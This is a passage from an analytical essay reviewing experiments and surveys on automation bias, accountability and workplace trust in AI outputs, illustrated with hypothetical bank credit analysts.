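In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more accepted more of its wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking accepted less. The employees keenest on a new tool may therefore be the worst at catching its mistakes.

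### People who stop saying "I don't know"

An analyst who can't establish a figure can leave it blank and say so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also get advice from an AI.

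Across the groups that were not paid for accuracy, people answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 per cent correctly with it. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent of the time with it. In the other experiments, that share fell from between 17 and 36 per cent to 6 per cent or less. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

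Some participants must have known the correct answer, or been able to guess it, and typed the AI's wrong answer instead. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, so people with AI would presumably also have got about 27.5 per cent right without it. With it, they lost at least two-thirds of those correct answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. In most of the experiments, they showed people saved copies of its wrong answers. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The fall in accuracy to 9.2 per cent therefore doesn't show how people would do with a better assistant.

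The researchers argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong. This judges the participants in hindsight, an objection Fok and Weld also raise to the usual table of right and wrong reliance. The participants didn't know that the model was bad at film trivia, and asking an AI about a film is often a good idea. Employers should worry more that people became so confident in answers they couldn't confirm. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right. In that case, fewer blank answers may even be an improvement.

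Paying for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The payments raised accuracy among people with AI by five to seven percentage points. In the experiment that reminded people of the payment before every question, those with AI declined only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those without it. On these averages, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question and people without it lost about half a cent.

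In the last experiment, the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it. The results were much the same. When no money was at stake, people declined 1 per cent of the time instead of 35 per cent. Many office tools also give advice without being asked. Ruth never asks for an opinion on interest cover, because the draft already contains one when she opens the file.

### Whether expertise protects

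Professionals might be less likely to accept wrong outputs, since they know their subject and take it seriously. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were given the original recommendations, while the other half were given versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

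Physicians given the original advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given the faulty advice. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only three of the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases may have been about twice as large. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so the advice misled some of them even though they were free to ignore it.

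As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial therefore doesn't show that the training was useless, and it doesn't compare experienced physicians with novices.

Other studies do compare people with different levels of experience, and most find that wrong AI advice misleads experienced people less. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6 per cent and that of qualified radiographers by 4.3 per cent. *Diagnostic accuracy of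 otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, found the strongest bias towards wrong AI advice among medical students and none among clinicians with at least 11 years' experience.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found an even sharper contrast, though with only nine radiologists. They looked at places where a commercial AI system had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 63 per cent of their ratings of these places without AI, but in only 23 per cent with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 per cent with or without AI, and they read the scans about a quarter faster with it. The software did help the inexperienced readers find real aneurysms. They found all of them with it and only 69 per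 cent without it.

Experts find it much harder to notice something the software has missed than to reject a spot it has wrongly marked. Sánchez reports a small study of ten trained breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. Ruth's failure to notice the broken loan terms was an omission error of the same kind.

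Experience in the task may also do little to teach people how reliable a tool is. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. An expert's confidence in her own judgment makes her less accurate when the tool is better than she is, as happened with the experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment. A senior credit analyst is probably better than a trainee at spotting a strange ratio, but the bank has less reason to expect her to notice a missing note unless she reads the accounts.

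### From the laboratory to the office

The AI advice in these experiments was much less accurate than that of current tools. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases. Shaw and Nave used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and they had to instruct their chatbot to give it because good models had largely stopped making that mistake. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) quotes published scores on the same type of puzzle. People solved 38 per cent and gave the tempting wrong answer 55 per cent of the time, while ChatGPT-4 solved 96 per cent in 2023 and almost never gave the tempting answer.

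Even so, access to this bad chatbot raised people's average accuracy from about 46 to 51 per cent. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14. If people had behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would have lowered average accuracy only by being wrong on more than about 64 per cent of the puzzles, and with an error rate of 4 per cent, people would have solved about 69 per cent. These experiments are therefore a poor argument for taking AI away from staff, but they are more useful as evidence about the errors that remain.

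When a tool makes fewer errors, people may accept a larger share of them, because they encounter errors less often and have had more good experiences with the tool. If staff accept 80 per cent of the wrong outputs from a tool that is wrong half the time, they accept 40 errors in every 100 outputs. If they accept 95 per cent of the wrong outputs from a tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, they accept about two. The second tool is far safer, even though staff catch only 5 per cent of its errors.

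The tasks also differ from office work. Nobody could work out the answers to the film questions by careful thought, and the participants had no document to consult, whereas Ruth has the accounts. This suggests office workers can do better. The puzzles give less reason for optimism, because many participants accepted wrong answers even though a quick check would have exposed many of them. For example, if the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs a dollar more, together they cost $1.20, not $1.10.

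Most participants were also new to the task and had only a few cents at stake, while an employee could lose a client or a job. Payment made people less likely to accept wrong answers, so higher stakes might help further, but Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger sums or a threat to people's reputation would close the gap. Employees also use the same tool for months and could learn where it fails, but they need feedback to do so, and at work it often comes late. If a bank lends to a weak company because of a wrong ratio in an AI-written draft, the loan may take two years to go bad, and by then nobody may connect it with the error.

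*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary work. Participants supervised an AI agent that wrote code and sometimes left a defect with no visible sign. They were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results didn't correct this. Those who found a defect tended to have spent longer on the task.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. But at a bank where nine summaries in ten are sound, Ruth will usually read several sound ones between an obvious failure and the next silent one.

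## How unclear responsibility reduces checking

Ruth's bank decides how many files she has to clear, whether anyone reads a summary after her, and whether anyone will ask why she signed it. These arrangements can affect whether she opens the accounts, even if the tool and her skills stay the same. Two recent sets of experiments changed what people believed about their responsibility for an output and then looked at how they reviewed it.

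### Having to justify an approval

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 retail employees, to test whether people become more complacent about AI outputs when they feel less accountable for monitoring them. They use "complacency" to mean an employee's fairly deliberate choice to leave AI output unchecked.

In Study 1A, about 200 participants played employees of a marketing agency whose client, a clothing shop, wanted four social media posts. They read the shop's opening hours and its collection and delivery terms, then accepted or rejected each of four posts supposedly written by an AI. Two posts were accurate. The third said the shop was open 24 hours a day, although it never stayed open past 5 p.m. The fourth promised free shipping on all orders, but only orders over $50 qualified.

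Le and Kunz told one group to verify everything thoroughly, submit the posts to a manager and justify their decisions before anything went to the client. They told the other group that a basic check was enough and that the posts could go out without a manager's review. People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, and those with higher scores were more likely to accept the two false posts. Complacency did not reliably affect whether they accepted the accurate ones.

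The effects were modest. Felt accountability differed between the two groups by only 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. People who felt one point less accountable were, on average, 0.30 points more complacent, and each point of complacency raised the odds of accepting the 24-hour post by about 75 per cent. By these figures, the looser instructions would raise acceptance from, say, 50 per cent to about 52. In Study 2, which used an email for a car dealership, the instructions changed felt accountability by 2.8 points, and the same calculation gives a rise from 50 to 57 per cent.

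Even this calculation assumes that feeling less accountable makes people complacent, which the analysis doesn't establish. Le and Kunz randomly assigned people to the two groups, so comparing the groups directly would have shown the effect of the instructions. Their regressions instead use each person's own rating of how accountable they felt. A conscientious person probably feels accountable under either set of instructions and also checks more carefully, which would produce the same correlation. Le and Kunz don't report how many false posts each group accepted, and they linked felt accountability to accepting false posts only indirectly, through complacency.

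The instructions also differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The promise of a manager's review may even have made people less careful, since someone else would look at the posts.

### Workload, teams and outcomes

The later studies varied the working conditions. In Study 3, participants processed a refund for an electronics shop, and the AI's report left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Participants had either a long, detailed procedure to follow or a simple one, and some also had several other urgent tasks. How accountable participants felt was clearly related to complacency only among those who had both the detailed procedure and the urgent tasks. Ruth is in a similar position, with her long sets of accounts and her Friday deadline.

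In Study 4, participants arranged appointments at a clinic, and the AI's schedule ignored a doctor's request for a break. Complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's output if they worked in a closely connected team, but not if they worked alone. This was despite team participants being told that errors could disrupt everyone's work, while those working alone were told that errors would do little harm. However, Le and Kunz measured only participants' stated willingness to oversee the output, not whether they checked it.

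They attribute the result to diffusion of responsibility, which means that people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom while another student seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four other people were listening.

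Study 5 compared two ways of judging staff who handled a warranty claim. The AI's letter blamed the customer's power supply for a fault in a television, although the diagnostic report suggested a defect in the set. Some participants expected their employer to judge them on whether they followed the claims procedure, whatever the result, while others expected to be judged on the result, including the customer's satisfaction. More complacent participants were more likely to follow the AI's incorrect letter if they expected to be judged on procedure, but complacency made no reliable difference among those who expected to be judged on the result.

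This is weak support for judging staff on outcomes, because people with an average level of complacency were about equally prone to error under both arrangements. Older research mostly favours accountability for process. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people tend to think more carefully when they expect to justify how they reached a decision than when they expect others to judge only the result.

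The two findings may be compatible, because "process" can mean different things. Le and Kunz's participants had to show they had followed a procedure, which a person can do without thinking much. Ruth's bank could instead ask her to explain how she knew the interest cover was right. Judging her on outcomes would be slow and would depend partly on luck, since some badly checked loans are repaid anyway.

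### When the AI is called an employee

Some firms blur responsibility through the way they describe AI. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, of Boston University, and Hsu and other colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Some 31 per cent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their organisation lists AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) on its organisational or workflow charts.

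In the experiment, the researchers gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. All three groups received the same documents, but the researchers told one group that the managers had used an AI tool to draft them, another that a human employee called Alex had written them, and the third that ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to the manager, had written them.

Among the 813 managers analysed, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool did not reliably change, on average, how many errors they caught, how often they asked for another review or whom they held accountable. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their org charts. The table compares the two labels for those managers only. Each figure in the last column is the average for the "AI tool" label plus the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label.

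| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Accuracy score out of 100, which also counts false alarms | 44 | 37 |
| Managers who asked for another review when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Share of accountability managers gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Several of these results are quoted without the comparison they belong to. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 identified 18 per cent fewer errors, but doesn't mention the subgroup. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) specifies that the figure compares an AI employee with a chatbot, but also leaves out the subgroup. The 18 per cent probably refers to the fall in errors caught from 37 to 30 per cent. The working paper's headline figure, 16 per cent, refers to the accuracy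 score. The 44 per cent rise in escalation is the increase in requests for another review from 50 to 72 per cent, and personal accountability fell by nine percentage points, from 51 to 42.

To explain the effect, Wiles told HRD (*The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*) that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve had made it. According to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, one manager in the study worked with an agent named Kevin, and colleagues would ask why Kevin had made a mistake.

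The same managers did no worse when they thought the author was human, so the word "employee" can't be the whole explanation. In The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles suggests that managers feel responsible for the mistakes of the people they manage and the tools they use. But they may see an AI employee's mistakes as a problem for the technical team, or for the executives who wanted AI employees.

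Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, describes the rise in escalation as buck-passing, but the reward scheme makes it harder to interpret. Managers gained tickets for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost tickets if they had caught more than half. On average these managers caught well under half, so asking for help was often the right decision. In this subgroup, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers who made the right decision about escalation by about 17 percentage points. They reviewed the documents less well, but more of them got help when they needed it, which at work takes up a colleague's time.

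The evidence for the shift in accountability is weaker than the evidence for the fall in accuracy. Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned the labels but not the organisations, and organisations with AI agents on their charts tend to be larger and keener on AI. The researchers found no similar pattern when they divided managers by firm size, industry or daily use of AI, but the organisations may differ in other ways. The subgroup is also small: if it included 23 per cent of the 813 managers, each label had only about 60 of them.

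Managers at these organisations were slightly more likely than others to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66 against 59 per cent), so an employer that only asked them how carefully they check would be reassured.

### Gaps in governance

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked bankers what most hindered the safe expansion of AI in banking. Some 36 per cent chose model governance and validation, more than twice the share who chose fairness. When asked where AI agents posed the greatest risk because of automation without enough human control, 33 per cent chose lending and underwriting, where Ruth works. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services to banks, and respondents had to choose one answer to each question. The survey therefore shows what worries bankers most, but little about how particular gaps in governance change the way staff check. The time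 and effort a check takes, and what the worker gains from it, help explain that.

When nobody is clearly responsible for an output, each person involved has less reason to check it. At Ruth's bank, a faulty summary might be the fault of the analyst who signed it, the technology team that chose the tool or the committee that approved the loan. If the rules don't make clear who is responsible, each can reasonably expect the others to take some of the blame, and so has less to lose by not checking. Ryan Hildebrand, the chief innovation officer of Bankwell Bank, told American Banker that the danger lies in managers "outsourcing judgement they are accountable for". Few banks seem to have settled such questions. In ProSight's *AI in Risk Management*, only 12 per cent of banks' chief risk officers called their framework for AI governance and approvals highly developed.

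A bank might respond by asking for more signatures, but several sign-offs can weaken each check. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, an undetected error costs $500, and a check that finds 60 per cent of errors is worth $6 and costs $4. If a second person will check the same output equally well, the first check prevents only the errors that the second person would miss, so it is worth 40 per cent of $6, or $2.40. The second check is also worth only $2.40, because the first has already caught 60 per cent of the errors.

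Each of the two would therefore check if she knew the other wouldn't, and skip the check if she thought the other would. If both assume the other is checking, neither checks. This can happen even if both care about the firm's whole loss and not just their own share.

Two independent reviewers who each find 60 per cent of errors will together find 84 per cent. But if both check less carefully because someone else is also signing off, and each finds less than about 37 per cent, they will together find fewer errors than one careful reviewer working alone. They may also not be independent, since the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and may take it as evidence that the figures are right.

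Speed targets penalise staff for time spent checking. If Ruth's manager counts the files she clears each week, every hour she spends going through the accounts lowers her total. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who respond rationally to their own costs, and shows that small differences in their ability to check can make them behave very differently. Suppose, in the same example, that a worker bears the full $500 loss from an error. A $4 check is then worthwhile if she would find more than 40 per cent of errors. A worker who would find 41 per cent checks everything and lets through about 12 of the 20 errors in a thousand outputs, while one who would find 39 per cent checks nothing and lets through all 20.

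If a speed target raises the personal cost of a check from $4 to $5, the threshold rises from 40 to 50 per cent, and the worker who finds 41 per cent of errors stops checking too. Her manager will see that she clears more files, but not that she has stopped checking them.

Without a record of what staff reviewed, Ruth's signature looks the same after a seventy-minute check as after a two-minute skim. Her manager can't ask her to justify an approval in any detail, and careful analysts only look slow. Glean, which sells AI software to businesses, reports that workers spend an average of 6.4 hours a week supplying AI with context, checking its outputs and fixing its mistakes. It says workers start to skimp on this work when employers don't track, budget for or reward it. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 17 per cent of respondents named "shadow AI" as the greatest human risk to AI safety. The term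 usually means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. A firm that doesn't know its staff are using a tool has no record of whether they check its outputs.

A check is also less useful when staff have no channel for reporting errors. Suppose Ruth notices that the tool has divided last year's profit by this year's interest. If she corrects the figure and tells nobody, she prevents one error. If she can report it, the bank might find that the tool makes the same mistake whenever accounts have a certain layout, and fix the problem before it affects ten more summaries. Without a channel, her colleagues keep trusting the tool's ratios, and each has to discover the fault alone.

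Bankers' answers about reporting failures to regulators hint that banks' internal channels for reporting AI errors may also be weak. When Wolters Kluwer asked respondents in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared, 38 per cent chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34 per cent chose "kill switches", procedures for shutting a model down. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* adds the two figures in its headline and overstates them, since a bank can be least prepared in an area and still have something in place. The question was also about reporting to regulators, not to colleagues, but a bank that doesn't collect errors from its own staff will have trouble reporting them to anyone else.

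### Trust without safeguards

Firms with weak governance may still trust their AI a great deal. SAS, which sells data and AI software, commissioned the research company IDC to survey 2,375 IT and business leaders for its *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025). According to a SAS blog post, 78 per cent of organisations said they had complete trust in AI, but only 40 per cent had reached an advanced level on IDC's index of investment in responsible and reliable AI.

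The organisations that invested least in such safeguards rated generative AI as 200 per cent more trustworthy than traditional AI, such as machine learning, according to SAS's announcement of the study. The figure compares two kinds of AI within one group of organisations, so it doesn't show that organisations with few safeguards trust generative AI more than those with many.

The ranking is still odd because a chatbot's errors are harder to measure. Leaders who don't test their tools may judge them by how convincing they sound. Or organisations that are new to AI may invest little in safeguards and have used only chatbots. IDC asked leaders about trust but didn't observe whether their staff checked anything. SAS also has a commercial interest in persuading firms that they need more trustworthy systems.

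IDC found that trust in AI didn't match its trustworthiness at nearly 46 per cent of organisations, which either relied too much on unproven systems or underused reliable ones.

### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the packaging company defaults on its £2 million loan and the bank looks for the cause. The investigators find a summary, signed by Ruth, that has a wrong ratio and doesn't mention the broken loan terms. They could easily conclude that she failed to do her job.

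The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like Ruth's a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

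One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators thought the valve had closed because an indicator light in the control room had gone out, but the light went out whenever the system signalled the valve to close, whether or not it did. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although the instruments had misled them.

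Ruth's case is less clear-cut. She deserves some of the blame for the wrong ratio, because she could have found it by looking at the right column of the accounts. It is harder to blame her for missing the note on page 41 if her manager gave her too little time to read the accounts and nobody told her that the tool leaves things out.

People may also be quicker to blame a reviewer who works with AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that participants assigned more responsibility to a person who had worked with an AI than to one who had worked with another human. The amount of harm made no significant difference. The person seemed more autonomous when the partner was an AI, which appeared to explain much of the effect.

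Some of the managers in the study by Wiles and colleagues judged themselves the opposite way, feeling less responsible when they thought an AI employee had written the documents. The two studies used different people and tasks. If both results hold in offices, a reviewer may feel less responsible than usual when she signs an output, then get more blame than usual when it turns out to be wrong. As Kropp told Rogelberg (2026) for *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, "There's no performance reviews for AI." A person has to take the blame in the end, whatever the law says about who is liable.

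The obvious remedy is to name one person who answers for each output, and Le, Kunz and Wiles all recommend clear individual accountability. But naming someone might only decide in advance who gets blamed. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) argues that naming an owner was the easy part for most organisations, and few can show that the owner has real authority.

Ruth can prevent errors only if she has time to read the accounts and can send a bad draft back without missing her targets. Pressure to justify her decisions may make her more suspicious of the draft, but, like Shaw and Nave's hurried participants, she may not have time to find the error.

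If an analyst expects to be blamed for errors she has no time to find, she also has a good reason to stop using the tool. Daniel writes his own summaries, so he at least knows where every figure came from when he signs them.

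## How staff come to distrust AI outputs

Daniel began to distrust the tool after he found a bad mistake in one of its drafts. He second-guessed the next few drafts and traced figures he would once have accepted. Then he started rewriting summaries even when he had found nothing wrong with them, and now he deletes the drafts unread. A colleague with similar doubts pastes her accounts into a chatbot that the bank has never approved. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time and have not observed the whole sequence, so the order is a reasonable guess.

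### Why one bad draft can be enough

Giving up on the tool after one bad draft can be rational. Daniel needs seventy minutes to check a draft and ninety to write a summary himself. If he starts again whenever he finds a serious error, he spends 160 minutes when a draft is faulty. He can therefore expect to save time by using the drafts only if he thinks fewer than about 22 per cent of them are faulty (the 20 minutes a sound draft saves, divided by the 90 needed to replace a faulty one).

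Suppose he first thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the tool got one draft in ten wrong, and a 20 per cent chance that it got half of them wrong. He then expected 18 per cent of drafts to be faulty, so it made sense to try the tool. If the first draft he checks is faulty, he can revise his estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. He should now expect 32 per cent of drafts to be faulty, which is a good reason to stop using the tool.

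Two sound drafts in a row would bring the estimate back down to 21 per cent, and using the tool would make sense again. But Daniel has stopped reading the drafts, so he could go on distrusting the tool long after it has improved. Ruth trusts it too much, but she still uses it and may come across an error.

Programmers often describe how distrust begins. According to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), a summary of the question-and-answer site's annual survey, 66 per cent of developers were spending more time fixing AI code that was almost right. About 75 per cent said they would still ask another person when they didn't trust the AI's answer.

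People also give up on AI for reasons other than errors. Half of the US workers in a WalkMe survey said they had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than it would have taken by hand (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*). WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, says employees quietly go back to their old way of working, which he blames on disconnected tools that each need a separate login.

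### Algorithm aversion

Adika also complains that if AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time and people 10 per cent, everyone talks about the AI's mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested a similar idea in *Algorithm Aversion*, the paper that popularised the term.

In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done on a business degree. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Participants first saw the model's results on 15 past applicants, their own results, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

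People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was the better forecaster. This was true even of those who had watched it beat them. The pattern held when people forecast which US states had the most airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also held when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

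In the first study, people who had seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.1 for those who hadn't. Seeing their own results hardly changed people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

The model forecast better than the participants, but still not well. Its forecasts for the practice students were off by about 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own. Its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 of a possible $10, and their own would have earned $1.38. People who saw the model's results were right to think less of it, but they didn't judge their own forecasts by the same standard.

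They also had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. Daniel can keep the company history from a draft and recalculate the ratios, so he has less reason to reject all of it.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants.

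People moved 45 per cent of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30 per cent when they thought people had. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds would move to about 150 in the first case and 147 in the second. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

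The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model if they hadn't seen any results. Logg and colleagues say people often overlook this when they cite Dietvorst and colleagues' paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. So aversion seems to depend largely on seeing errors, though Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred a computer's advice after it had made mistakes.

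The alternative to the algorithm also matters. People's preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. It also weakened among national security professionals, who relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. An analyst who could write the summary herself has expertise and is choosing between the tool's work and her own, so she may turn against the tool sooner than most.

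Other explanations have weaker support. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports a suggestion that people accept algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. But in both papers' main tasks, people made judgments about strangers and could win money for themselves. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm once they learned something about it.

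The kind of error may matter as much as the number of errors. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, so they read too much into an AI's failure on a task that people find easy. Using the wrong year's profit is a basic mistake, and Daniel might conclude that a tool that makes it can't be trusted with anything harder. That would be a sound inference about a trainee, but a language model can fail at easy tasks and still do well at hard ones.

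### When one tool's failure damages another

People may also lose trust in systems that had nothing to do with the error. In *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. If a government algorithm makes a mistake over benefits, people expect other algorithms to fail too, but they treat an official's mistake as more particular to that official. The researchers think this is because people see AI systems as an outside group whose members are all much alike.

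The research was on the public's reactions to government services, so the effect on staff is uncertain. If it does apply to staff, an error in a credit summary would make the bank's analysts doubt the software that looks for forged documents. That doubt would be mistaken if the two systems work differently, but fairly sensible if both run on the same rented language model, because they may share its weaknesses.

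### What Deloitte's surveys measured

The consulting firm Deloitte tracks employees' trust in their employers' AI through a survey called TrustID. In *Bridging the AI Trust Gap*, Slack-Jorgensen (2025) repeats two of its best-known findings, that trust fell by 31 per cent for generative AI and 89 per cent for AI agents between May and July 2025. She presents both figures as describing employees in general, but in the May–July edition of Deloitte's *Workforce Trust with AI* (2025) they describe only frontline workers.

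They are also percentage changes in a net score. Deloitte asks employees whether they agree with statements about their employer's AI, such as that it produces accurate outputs, and subtracts the percentage who disagree from the percentage who agree. The score can range from −100 to +100. If 45 per cent agree and 30 per cent disagree, the score is 15. If 2.5 per cent of employees then switch from agreeing to disagreeing, it falls to 10. The 31 per cent figure reflects a drop of about that size.

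The table compares the groups. Deloitte calculated the percentages before rounding the scores. The figures for all workers' trust in agentic AI come from the November edition of Deloitte's *Workforce Trust with AI* (2025).

| | Generative AI, May to July | Reported fall | Agentic AI, May to July | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline workers | 15 to 10 | 31% | 14 to 2 | 89% |
| Corporate workers | 34 to 21 | 38% | 26 to 15 | 44% |
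| All workers | 21 to 14 | 35% | 18 to 7 | 61% |

All three groups lost 11 or 12 points of trust in agentic AI. The reported falls range from 44 to 89 per cent only because the groups started from different scores. For generative AI, the widely quoted 31 per cent fall is the smallest in the table. Corporate workers' trust dropped by more than twice as many points.

The November edition follows trust in generative AI for longer and revises the May score to 22.

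| 2025 | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 24 | 24 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 16 |

The score fell by half between February and September, then recovered a little. It stayed positive even at its lowest point, meaning more people agreed with the statements than disagreed. This is Deloitte's latest edition, so the figures are more than a year old and don't cover current models.

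Trust was also higher among managers and leaders. From August to October, the score was 6 or 7 among temporary, junior and senior staff, 20 among managers, 28 among group leaders and 29 among senior leaders. Leaders may use AI for different tasks, or see fewer of its errors because staff have already corrected them. Either way, an executive who judges the tool by her own experience will probably overestimate how much her staff trust it.

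The surveys don't show why trust fell. Employees may have seen more errors or begun to compare their employer's tools with better ones they had at home.

### Unapproved tools

In the November edition, 37 per cent of workers whose employers offered generative AI said they used unapproved tools. Most of them also used approved tools, and just 3 per cent of workers used only unapproved ones. That group gave their employer's AI scores close to zero, compared with 13 for workers overall.

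Distrust only partly explains why staff use unapproved tools. In the May–July edition, 43 per cent of workers who had generative AI available used them. Their most common reasons were that these tools were easier to access (45 per cent) or more familiar (42 per cent). Some 37 per cent called them better and more accurate, or about one in six of all workers who had generative AI available. The use of unapproved tools also fell from one edition to the next while trust was falling, so people who lost faith in the official tool didn't simply move to another.

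Those who do move may end up checking less. Daniel's colleague doubts the bank's tool but may trust her own chatbot completely.

### What happened among programmers

Stack Overflow's surveys appeared to show a sharp loss of trust in 2025. The share of developers who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent, according to Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools*. The share who trusted it fell from 43 to 33 per cent, as Rowe (2025) reports in *Survey*. Stack Overflow's own summary gives a fall from 40 to 29 per cent, perhaps because the figures cover different respondents.

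Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that a neutral answer added in 2025 shifted some responses. That might explain part of the fall in trust, but a neutral option should also draw people away from distrust, which rose by 15 points.

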